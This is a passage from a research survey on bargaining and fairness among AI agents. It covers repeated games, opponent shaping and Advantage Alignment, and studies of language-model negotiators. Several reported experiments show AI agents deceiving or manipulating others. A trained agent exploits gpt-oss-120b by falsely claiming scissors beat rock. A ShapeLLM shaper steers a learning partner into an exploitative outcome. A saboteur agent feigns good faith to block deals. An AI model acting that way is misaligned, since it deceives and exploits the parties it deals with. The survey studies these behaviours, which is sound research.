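The researchers used two learning methods that earlier work had found to produce cooperation. LOLA is a form of opponent shaping, in which a learner takes into account its effect on the other's learning. The other method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a separate policy for punishment. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and punishes when it detects a defection. The researchers trained some of these agents to maximise the utilitarian total and others to maximise an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

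To avoid favouring one standard of fairness over the other, the researchers scored each pair under each welfare function in the experiment, from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (the best possible result), and kept the higher score. A pair could therefore score 1 by doing perfectly on either standard.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, agents did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play when they had the same welfare function, and much worse when they had different ones. LOLA agents had no explicit welfare function, but in the concert game different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes. Each pair did well in self-play, but agents from different pairs failed to coordinate.

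The scores for the tit-for-tat agents in the new Coin Game give more detail. "Both" marks agents that could switch between the two standards.

| Row player's standard | Column player: utilitarian | Column player: inequity-averse | Column player: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents held different standards, they scored 0.12, which is near-total failure, but they scored 0.92 with the roles reversed. As with 7/6 and 5/6, the likely reason is that players clash when each holds the standard that favours itself and get along when each holds the one that favours the other. If so, disagreement about what is fair is harmful mainly when each side's standard serves its own interests.

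These results come from small games in which the tit-for-tat agents knew each other's rewards. The researchers discarded some training runs, including utilitarian runs of the concert game that had settled on the egalitarian outcome. The LOLA agents in the new Coin Game almost all learned something close to an egalitarian outcome, so they provide little evidence about agents with opposed standards in that game.

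### Agents that can change their norm

In the concert game, the original tit-for-tat agents did not treat a different standard of fairness as defection, but they had no other response to it and kept miscoordinating. In the new Coin Game, they mistook some fair-minded moves for defection and punished them.

Stastny and colleagues therefore proposed *norm-adaptive* policies, which can follow at least two norms and choose between them based on what has happened so far. Each norm includes a prescribed behaviour, a way of judging that someone has deviated from it, and a punishment for deviating. The adaptive version of tit-for-tat starts with one welfare function from a list of acceptable ones. If the other player seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its list. It punishes only if the behaviour looks like real defection. Two agents that redraw at random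 from the same two welfare functions have an even chance of matching each time, so they need two draws on average.

It was often enough for one agent to accept more than one standard of fairness. The failing pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent could also accept the utilitarian standard, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent could also accept the inequity-averse one. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two lists had nothing in common. The designers had to write these lists and the switching procedure by hand. *ConventionPlay* (2026) also considers adaptive policies that follow different conventions with different partners, but it scores partners by their joint return, which leaves out the conflict over who gets more.

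### Flexible agents can be exploited

If an agent accepts either standard of fairness and its partner accepts only one, they will end up following the partner's. In the concert game, a flexible player 1 gets 2 against a partner that insists on Stravinsky, although it could have had 4. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness (cooperating with many kinds of partner) and exploitability.

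They support it with an argument about equilibria. Suppose player 1 follows its part of the Bach equilibrium while player 2 follows its part of the Stravinsky equilibrium. Player 1 cannot then average more than 2. Otherwise it would gain by abandoning its part of the Stravinsky equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 cannot average more than 1. Each player therefore does no better by holding out than by giving in, and may do much worse. If both respond to deviations with permanent punishment, they may retaliate endlessly, even though each policy is optimal with a partner that shares its standard.

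A policy that avoids this loss against every reasonable partner has to make concessions, and a partner can profit from them by refusing to concede. Suppose each developer decides beforehand whether its agent will accept either concert or insist on its favourite. If two flexible agents attend each concert half the time, and the rounds they lose while settling are negligible, the developers face these average payoffs:

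| | Player 2 is flexible | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one developer's agent insists and the other's is flexible. Each developer prefers the equilibrium in which its own agent insists, so choosing how flexible to be is another bargaining problem. In a third equilibrium, each developer has its agent insist with probability 1/3, so one time in nine both agents insist and get nothing.

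In a simulation in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), two agents that always played a best response stuck to their own favourite options and earned nothing. But the same type of agent got its preferred outcome every time against agents that learned from their rewards, because the learners adapted to it.

Better reasoning may not resolve these disagreements. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that as AI systems become more capable, agents with the same goal will tend to have fewer coordination failures, but outcomes may get worse when agents' goals conflict. Normative disagreement has elements of both cases, since the agents all want a deal but prefer different ones.

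### Three premises and their objections

The case for expecting such failures among deployed agents can be put as follows:

1. Developers will give their agents different reasonable standards of fairness.
2. Agents with different standards will not reliably settle the difference themselves.
3. No third party will reliably settle it for them.

If all three hold, some agents that want to cooperate will fail to do so.

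Developers could avoid disagreements about fairness by adopting the same default standard, or their models could learn the same one from similar training data. One candidate is the Nash solution. Singh and colleagues treat consistency with it as a core requirement for trustworthy negotiating agents, and they built a system that steers proposed payoffs towards it. The system achieved 99.45 per cent of the attainable Nash efficiency on synthetic problems, but only 88.67 and 54.24 per cent on two collections of human negotiations.

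Language models seem to have similar habits. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 16 models played a set of games in every possible pairing. In the demand game, their average demands were between 32 and 51 per cent of the total, so for most pairs the two averages would add up to no more than the total. But the game is symmetric in its usual form, which makes an even split the obvious answer.

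Shared habits are less helpful when the parties' needs differ. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), negotiating language models asked for identical amounts of a resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents behaved symmetrically when their valuations were close, but switched abruptly to selfish best responses when the gap was large. The symmetric default therefore disappears in the cases where the parties are most likely to disagree about what is fair.

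Even identical agents can fail to coordinate. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 language models that they were playing copies of themselves, and allowed one move and no messages. On a scale where −1 is the worst joint outcome, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 the best joint outcome, Google's small Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in Battle of the Sexes. The two commercially hosted models scored above 0. The paper suggests that identical reasoning helps copies choose the same action but gives them no way to take different roles. If each copy decides to choose its own favourite, their choices don't match.

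Agents that can talk could announce their standards and agree on one before bargaining. This should help when both are somewhat flexible, but an announcement gives neither side a reason to concede. The bound on what two insistent players can earn holds even if they can exchange messages. Agents may also misstate their preferences. In the opening example, if player 1 claims to value its share at only 50x, the egalitarian rule gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3.

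Tests with language models suggest that messages can even hinder coordination. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents play a ten-round Battle of the Sexes, in which coordinating gave one agent 10 points and the other 7. Without messages, pairs running on GPT-4o went from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination. When each agent sent one message before every round, they improved only slightly. These averages combine agents prompted to be cooperative with agents prompted to be selfish, and the rewards varied widely, so they are weak evidence of how newer models would use a discussion about fairness.

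A platform could act as a mediator and either impose a deal or propose one. It might not need to know each side's payoffs. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) develops a mediated solution that uses the direction in which each party wants the outcome to move. But a mediator still needs a rule for choosing among efficient deals, and parties that disagree about fairness may also disagree about that rule. Either party can reject the mediator unless the market requires its use.

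Another approach is to improve what happens if the dispute ends badly, without changing the original dispute. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the agents' instructions that guarantees every party will be at least as well off as they would otherwise have been. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers programs that can take each other's inner workings into account and renegotiate when the default outcome is inefficient. In the 7/6 example, the programs could first establish that both would get nothing, then look for a better outcome.

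But there may be several such improvements, and the parties may prefer different ones. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) analyses this choice as a bargaining problem in which the parties play the original game if they fail to agree. Allowing side payments tended to make the choice harder, because the parties could then transfer gains to each other. A mediator or a renegotiation procedure can therefore make failure less harmful without settling who should get more.

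### Language models have not faced the same test

No published experiment appears to have used language models to repeat the central test by Stastny and colleagues. Such an experiment would require training or instructing agents to follow different but reasonable standards, checking that each succeeds in self-play, and then pairing them in an asymmetric bargaining problem. Existing experiments cover parts of this design.

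The closest study to this case is *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), in which two language models negotiate over scarce hospital resources for patients with different needs and chances of survival. No single allocation satisfies every ethical principle. One agent consults documents containing ethical rules, while the other has no guidance or is given toxic prompts or biased documents. This differs from a dispute between, say, an egalitarian and a utilitarian, who would each have an ethical framework.

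An older result suggests what a clash of norms might look like in repeated play. People often take turns in Battle of the Sexes, so that each gets their preferred outcome half the time. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even with a partner programmed to alternate, so the two coordinated only every other round. GPT-4 could correctly predict the partner's moves after a few rounds, but it did not act on those predictions. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, so at least part of the problem was a failure to use its predictions rather than a different view of fairness.

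Bargainers can also miss agreements without disputing how to share the gains. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a language model played three representatives, each seeking the best payoff for its own group. One requested a plan, another made the only offer, and any of the three could veto it. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, but the proposer offered one of these in only 6 of 60 games. When it also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, it did so in 31 of 60. The voters approved all 37 of these offers, so the proposer's choice of plan had blocked agreement.

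## How repeated play sustains a deal and how agents learn to reciprocate

After two parties agree on a division, one may still gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that round and the other earns 2. If both cut their prices, they earn 6 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round both sellers would undercut. Sellers that meet repeatedly can do better, because each can base its next price on what the other has done.

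### Threats that keep a deal in place

A seller with a *trigger strategy* charges the high price until its rival undercuts, and then charges the low price for ever. Suppose both sellers use this strategy and have the same discount factor d. A seller that keeps the deal earns 10 in every round, which is worth 10/(1 − d) in total. A seller that cheats earns 15 once and 6 in every later round, which is worth 15 + 6d/(1 − d). Multiplying both totals by 1 − d shows that keeping the deal is at least as good when 10 ≥ 15(1 − d) + 6d, or d ≥ 5/9. In general, the threat works if

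d ≥ (cheat − cooperate) / (cheat − punish)

where the terms are the payoffs per round from cheating, from cooperating and from the punishment that follows. A harsher punishment lowers the threshold. If a price war left both sellers with nothing, it would be 5/15, or 1/3. Slow detection raises it. If the rival needs two rounds to notice the low price, the cheater earns 15 twice, and the threshold becomes the square root of 5/9, about 0.75.

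The threat to fight a price war for ever is credible, since a seller that raised its price alone during the war would earn 2 instead of 6. But a single mistake ends the deal permanently. A milder strategy, *tit-for-tat*, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A seller facing tit-for-tat could undercut in every other round and earn 15, 2, 15, 2 and so on. This alternation earns no more than steady cooperation if 15 + 2d ≤ 10 + 10d, so tit-for-tat sustains the deal here only if the discount factor d is at least 5/8.

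Mistakes are costly for tit-for-tat too. If one of two tit-for-tat sellers undercuts by accident, the two then take turns undercutting, and each averages 8.5 instead of 10. When d is above 5/8, the seller who was undercut would do better to overlook the accident, so its threat to retaliate is not fully credible.

The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round, as it does in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026). The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − d), so a threshold of 5/9 means an average of only 2.25 rounds. For agents that trade every few seconds, the chance of meeting again probably matters more than interest. In theory, a known final round undermines cooperation, because nobody can punish cheating in it. If both sellers expect cheating in the last round, they have no reason to cooperate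 in the one before, and so on back to the first.

### Patience permits many divisions

The *folk theorem* describes what threats of this kind can sustain in games that repeat without a known end. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium produces any average payoffs they can achieve together, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. With three or more players, the version that excludes empty threats needs a further technical condition.

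Suppose the two sellers bargain over how to divide their joint profit of 20, and a cheater still earns 15 for one round. A seller with a share s keeps the deal if its discount factor d is at least (15 − s)/9. With a split of 12 and 8, the first seller needs a discount factor of only 1/3, but the deal holds only if d is at least 7/9, because the second seller needs that much. When d is exactly 5/9, only the even split holds. At 0.9, any split that gives each seller at least 6.9 holds. As d approaches 1, each seller only has to get more than the 6 it would earn in a price war.

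In Rubinstein's alternating-offers game, the players' patience determines a single division. In repeated play, greater patience makes more divisions possible, so something else, such as a convention or a shared standard of fairness, has to select one.

Patience may even favour unequal splits. Mandal and colleagues modelled evolving populations, with no AI agents, in which an offerer offers either half of a pie or a sliver of it. At the same time, an accepter demands either half or the sliver, and the deal fails only if a low offer meets a high demand. One of their strategies, the *complier*, starts with half and then copies its partner's last move. Two compliers always split evenly. If the sliver is 0.05, an offerer that always offers it gets nothing from a complier in the first round and 0.95 in every later round, because the complier then accepts the sliver. This averages 0.95d per round,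 against 0.5 for fair offers, so the stingy offerer does better once d exceeds about 0.53. Patience helps it because the punishment comes before the gain, the reverse of the order in the sellers' game.

In their simulations, even splits were therefore less common at d = 0.9 than at d = 0.3. An accepter that always demanded half was better than the complier at resisting offerers and accepters that always chose the sliver. But no fair pair of strategies they tested could resist every kind of unfair newcomer.

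### Why separate learners become greedy

The folk theorem shows that reciprocity can be an equilibrium, but agents still have to learn it. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent treats the other agent as part of a fixed environment. For example, agents in a prisoner's dilemma might get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. If the partner cooperates with probability p whatever the agent does, the agent gets 3p on average by cooperating and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + p, so training pushes the agent towards it. The same happens to the partner, so both learn to defect and get 1 each.

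Such a learner can discover cooperation if its partner already reciprocates, because the partner's reactions are then part of the environment. Reciprocity is hard to start when neither agent reciprocates yet. It benefits an agent by changing how its partner behaves later, and agents that treat each other as fixed ignore their effect on each other's learning.

Language models might avoid this trap, because their earlier training inclines them somewhat to cooperate. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves labelled A and B to disguise the game, the models at first cooperated some of the time but drifted into defection. They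 also became greedy in two games about dividing goods.

The first of these games comes from research on dividing mixed items. Lewis and colleagues (2017) built a well-known version in which two agents talk about how to split books, hats and balls, without knowing what the items are worth to each other. They trained a neural network to imitate human dialogues and then to win better deals by reinforcement learning. The game that Piche and colleagues used, which follows a 2018 variant by Cao and colleagues, has the same three kinds of item, but the values are public and the agents cannot talk. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to an agent, and in every round the agents value at least one kind differently.

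In the second game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each agent sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the agents receive coins in proportion to their requests. Both hands become public after the round, so an agent can discover a lie and respond later.

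The total payoff is highest when the agent with the winning hand takes all the coins and the other takes none. The winner gets 100, and because each agent wins half the time, both average 50 per round. But an agent with the losing hand can still ask for all ten coins and get five, which earns it 5 and reduces its partner's payoff by 50. If both always ask for everything, they average 27.5. Ordinary training led to this outcome, with the agents reporting their hands honestly and then asking for all the coins.

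### Taking the other agent's learning into account

LOLA, the opponent-shaping method that some agents used in the concert game, is short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), with θ₂ held constant. A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise

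V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

The second argument is the partner's parameters after its next learning step, of size η. The direction of that step depends on θ₁, so the agent can improve its payoff by adjusting θ₁ so that its partner learns to cooperate. In self-play, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists several weaknesses of LOLA. A LOLA agent has to know its partner's learning rule, looks only one learning step ahead, and relies on second derivatives that are hard to estimate. The computation required also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which Piche and colleagues consider impractical for language models.

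They therefore adapted a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. An action's *advantage* is how much better the agent can expect to do after taking it than it would on average in the same situation. Ordinary training makes the action in round t more or less likely in proportion to its advantage for the agent, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces that number with

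A₁(t) + β d · A₂(t) · S(t), where S(t) = d A₁(t − 1) + d² A₁(t − 2) + …

Here A₂(t) is the advantage for the partner, S(t) summarises how well recent rounds have gone for the agent, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Training favours actions that help the partner if recent rounds have gone well for the agent, and actions that hurt the partner if they have gone badly. The derivation assumes that the more valuable an action is to the partner, the more often the partner chooses it, so rewarding helpful behaviour makes that behaviour more common.

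For example, let β = 1 and d = 0.9, and suppose that the partner's greed in the first round left the agent with an advantage of −2. The agent now considers a retaliation with an advantage of −1 for itself and −3 for its partner. S is −1.8, so the total is −1 + 0.9 × (−3) × (−1.8) = 3.86, and training makes the retaliation more likely even though it hurts the agent. If the first-round advantage had been +2, the same action would score −5.86, and training would discourage it.

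The strength of the extra term, β, has to be chosen carefully. With β at zero, the method is ordinary training. When β was too high, the agents could increase the term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Training also requires the partner's rewards, though the finished agent does not. A developer has those rewards in self-play but would rarely get them from a competitor.

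### Reciprocity in language models

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 in ten-round games. During training, the agent played its current self about half the time and an earlier version of itself otherwise. They repeated the training eight times in each game and paired the trained agents with greedy agents and with unconditional cooperators. In the items game, both kinds of partner were simple programs. In the coins game, the greedy agents came from ordinary training and the cooperators from training on the sum of both agents' rewards.

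The next table gives average payoffs per round, with the first agent's payoff first.

| Pair | Items game | Coins game |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |

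Agents trained on the sum of rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other, averaging 49.9 in the coins game, but greedy partners exploited them badly. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment scored somewhat lower with each other but lost little to greedy partners. In one coins game, one of them responded to a greedy request by asking for more itself, then went back to cooperating when its partner did. These agents were not perfectly fair, since they took more than half of the gains when a partner cooperated unconditionally.

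Two of the eight training runs in the coins game ended with the agents playing greedily, and so did two in the items game. The average of 41.6 therefore combines two kinds of outcome. If the failed runs scored about 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. Results also depend on the model. With the same settings, all three runs of Olmo 3 7B broke down and the model began to produce malformed text. A prompt that told untrained models to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two richer games.

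Reciprocity was most useful against a partner that was still learning. The researchers kept one agent fixed and trained a new one, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to earn as much as possible from it. When the fixed agent was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at a low reasoning setting, the newcomer began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. The larger model sometimes accepted this, and in one such exchange it had spent its reasoning on arithmetic. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Against a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the newcomer learned to cooperate, because that was its most profitable response. (Learners that face scripted pricing rivals are in a similar position, which the section on collusion takes up.)

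These games had a fixed length, so by the argument about last rounds, cooperation should have broken down. But the researchers found no difference in practice between training with a fixed number of rounds and training with a random number. The agents seem to have learned a habit of reciprocity that works over most of the game, without reasoning backwards from its end.

### Steering a partner into a worse outcome

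An agent that can influence how its partner learns may also use that influence only for its own benefit. Garcia Segura and colleagues demonstrated this with ShapeLLM, a method that lets a language model observe how its partner changes over several rounds of training. Earlier methods used two linked agents, or a network with a separate memory for the partner's learning. ShapeLLM puts the same information into the prompt, as the last pair of moves and a running count of every outcome so far.

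In each training trial, the *shaper* and its partner play five episodes of 20 rounds. The partner is an ordinary learner that updates its weights after every episode. The shaper updates its weights only at the end of the trial, using its total payoff. It can therefore learn to give up some payoff in an early episode if this changes how its partner plays and so gains the shaper more in later ones. Both agents run on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

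Of these games, chicken most resembles bargaining over a lopsided split. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both swerve, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get −5 each. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

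| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0, so the partner was cooperating almost all the time while the shaper defected. The partner could have earned at least 1 by defecting, so the result is not an equilibrium that a well-informed partner would accept. The shaper began by cooperating often, cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a time to keep its partner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. The result depends on a partner that learns from its recent experience without recognising that the shaper is managing it.

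Games of Chicken ended in an equilibrium, and when one player was a shaper, it determined which one. Two ordinary learners settled on either of the two outcomes in which one swerves and the other goes straight, and their average of 2 reflects this mixture. The shaper quickly stopped swerving, and its partner learned to give way in every run. By influencing how its partner learns, a shaper can thus select the division that suits it from several possible ones, which patience cannot do.

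The shaper's extra information does not explain its success. An ordinary learner given a count of the outcomes within each episode did no better in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. It seemed to do better in chicken, but the advantage reversed when the researchers changed the partner's initial tendencies.

The same method helped both players in the stag hunt, where their interests coincide. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper brought about mutual cooperation only after the researchers doubled its reward for mutual cooperation to 6. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs did not work, because it then cooperated while its partner defected. Whether shaping produces reciprocity therefore depends on the shaper's rewards and on its training partners. Advantage Alignment agents practised against copies that were also shaping, whereas the ShapeLLM shaper practised against a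 learner that treated the shaper's behaviour as fixed.

The evidence comes from one small model that could answer only with a single word or letter. The mechanism also requires a partner that keeps training on its interactions with the shaper. Many deployed agents have fixed weights, which an opponent could not change by playing against them. An opponent could still exploit their existing habits, as happened to gpt-oss-120b.

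### Adapting through simulated opponents

An agent with fixed weights can still adapt through its prompt, but this is difficult for language models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate a sale 20 times, with the earlier negotiations in their prompts. They tried seven personas for each side, including "cunning", "fairness valuing" and "tit-for-tat". No persona was best against all the others, and in most pairings an agent earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

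Their remedy borrows from *fictitious play*, a classical model of learning in which a player assumes that its opponent will behave as it has on average in the past, and chooses the best reply. In conversation, an opponent hardly ever repeats the exact same message, so counting past moves is useless. The method uses language models for both steps:

1. A second model reads the past negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and plays its role. When unsure, it predicts a response that would favour the agent.
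2. The agent thinks of several different strategies, five by default, and writes a possible next message for each.
3. For each message, the agent and the simulated opponent play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the message that led to the highest simulated payoff.

The researchers tested the method in sales, where the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63, and in exchanges of two resources that each side valued differently. Besides Gemini, they used Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 against a Gemini opponent. For these three models, the method gave the largest average gain over the plain model in 11 of 12 combinations of model and role, although some margins were well within the error of ten runs. Turning on the models' own extended thinking was less dependable, lowering the average payoff in four of eight cases. The simulated opponent became more accurate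 as the history grew.

This kind of adaptation differs from reciprocity. In the sellers' game, the best reply to a rival's average behaviour is to undercut, however often the rival has cooperated. Liu and colleagues' method simulates reactions, but only to the end of the current negotiation, so it cannot account for the chance that a hard bargain today will make the opponent less generous next time. Both agents can still gain within a single negotiation, and in the resource game the total was highest when both used the method.

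### Knowing whom to trust

In a group, reciprocity also requires an agent to work out who cooperated and to treat each member accordingly. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, separated these two abilities. Five language-model agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, each with five issues such as budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes, and the agents had up to 15 rounds to find one. One agent was a saboteur that pretended to bargain in good faith but wanted every negotiation to fail. Every project had a deal that the four honest agents could all accept and could pass without the saboteur.

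After each project, the agents gave every other party a trust score between 0 and 1. These scores were the only thing they carried into the next project. The researchers compared three ways of producing the scores. In the first, agents reported good and bad behaviour, and a formula calculated the scores from those reports. In the second, agents followed a fixed set of criteria, and in the third they chose their own.

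In the main setting, with two honest agents prompted to bargain hard, 82.5 to 100 per cent of the assessments ranked the saboteur least trustworthy by the fifth project. The next table shows how often the groups agreed, in per cent. The ranges cover the three kinds of score.

| Group | No scores | Scores alone | Scores with advice on using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | 47 | 47–53 | 45–50.5 |
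| Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 41–46.5 | 50.5–53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 43–48.5 | 42.5–52.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 35.5–45 | 58–68.5 |

Scores alone never produced a statistically significant increase in agreement. But each condition had only ten sequences, so the estimates are imprecise, and scores may still help Gemini agents when there is one hard bargainer. Advice on how to use the scores raised agreement among Grok agents by up to 23 points over groups without scores. The advice did not help when the researchers fixed every score at 0.5, so the agents needed both informative scores and advice on using them.

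The advice raised agreement even without better scores. Sarker and colleagues took the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and gave them to Grok agents that received it. Agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points in the groups with one hard bargainer. Similarly, GPT-4 failed to act on its own predictions in Battle of the Sexes.

The agents' private reasoning suggests why they didn't use good information. Since the saboteur usually voted no, a deal needed all four honest agents' votes. Some honest agents trusted the proposer but held out for a better offer because many rounds remained. Others expected the saboteur to vote no, concluded that the deal would fail whatever they did, and voted against it themselves.

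## The bargaining habits language models bring with them

Two copies of a language model may split a surplus evenly the first time they bargain, before interaction could have formed a norm between them. They have the same weights and therefore the same tendencies, which come from training on human text and from later training to be a helpful assistant. A bargaining *habit* is a tendency like this, which every copy has before it interacts with any other agent.

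Agents' behavior in the first round and after their history is deleted helps to distinguish a habit from a norm they formed by interacting. To observe both, a researcher could run many populations of one model in the demand game with demands of 3, 5 and 7, delete all records of past rounds, and let the agents play on.

| Source of the norm | First round | After many rounds | First round after the wipe | After many more rounds |
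|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of even splits | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Chance precedents | Mixed demands | One split, varying by population | Mixed demands | One split, perhaps a new one |
| Habit in how agents react | Mixed demands | The same split almost everywhere | Mixed demands | The same split again |

The last row describes a habit that would not be visible from the first round alone, such as the bias towards M that Llama 3.1 agents showed in the naming game. Rerunning the population would reveal it.

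Wiping the bargaining history shows whether a norm is stored in that history or in the model's weights. It doesn't show whether a norm in the weights came from reinforcement learning on bargaining games or from earlier training. Only a comparison with the model before that reinforcement learning would show which tendencies it already had.

In most tests of negotiating language models, each negotiation starts without any record of earlier ones, so any pattern across negotiations must come from the model, the prompt or the rules of the game. Researchers can isolate the model's effect by giving different models the same prompt.

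### Fair offers and easy agreement

Much of the evidence on these habits comes from two games. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal. If they reject it, both get nothing. In the *dictator game*, the other player cannot reject the division. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive offer in the ultimatum game, but people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total.

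Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen comparisons, dating from 2022 to 2026, of language models with people. In the bargaining games, models tended to offer more equal splits than people did and to reject fewer unfair offers. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for people. GPT-4 did worse than people in Battle of the Sexes.

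Models came closer to equilibrium than people did in the *beauty contest*, in which each player picks a number and whoever is nearest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds, each step of reasoning about the other players lowers the best choice, until it reaches the equilibrium, which is the lowest number allowed. People usually stop after a few steps.

A model can be fairer than people but further from equilibrium. Defection is the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so GPT-3.5, which cooperated more than people did, was further from equilibrium. Teo's explanation is that people deviate from textbook solutions because their capacity to compute is limited, while models retrieve the solutions from their training text. This fits the beauty contest, but it doesn't explain why a model would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma or give money away in the dictator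 game, where the textbook answers are to defect and to keep everything.

Albayaydh and Zhao suggest another cause. Developers commonly train assistants on human ratings, and raters tend to favour agreeable answers. This can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to go along with whatever the other party seems to believe or want. In a negotiation, a sycophantic agent might concede early or accept the other side's description of what is fair. This remains a conjecture, but running the same model through the same negotiations before and after training on ratings would test it.

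Teo's review supports the direction of these differences better than their size, since few of the studies reported comparable effect sizes and two had no human comparison. Most of the models named in the studies are from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, and their results vary. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Llama 2 was more cooperative than people, and Llama 3 less so. In one study, as models' reasoning ability rose, their play in the ultimatum game moved towards the theoretical solution and away from human results. If that holds generally, newer models may be less generous.

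A richer game shows what players can lose by agreeing easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips. Each player began with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private, random value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Each player had three turns to propose a trade, which the other two could accept or refuse. The researchers ran the game with 216 people, then used the same starting positions with two language models from May 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

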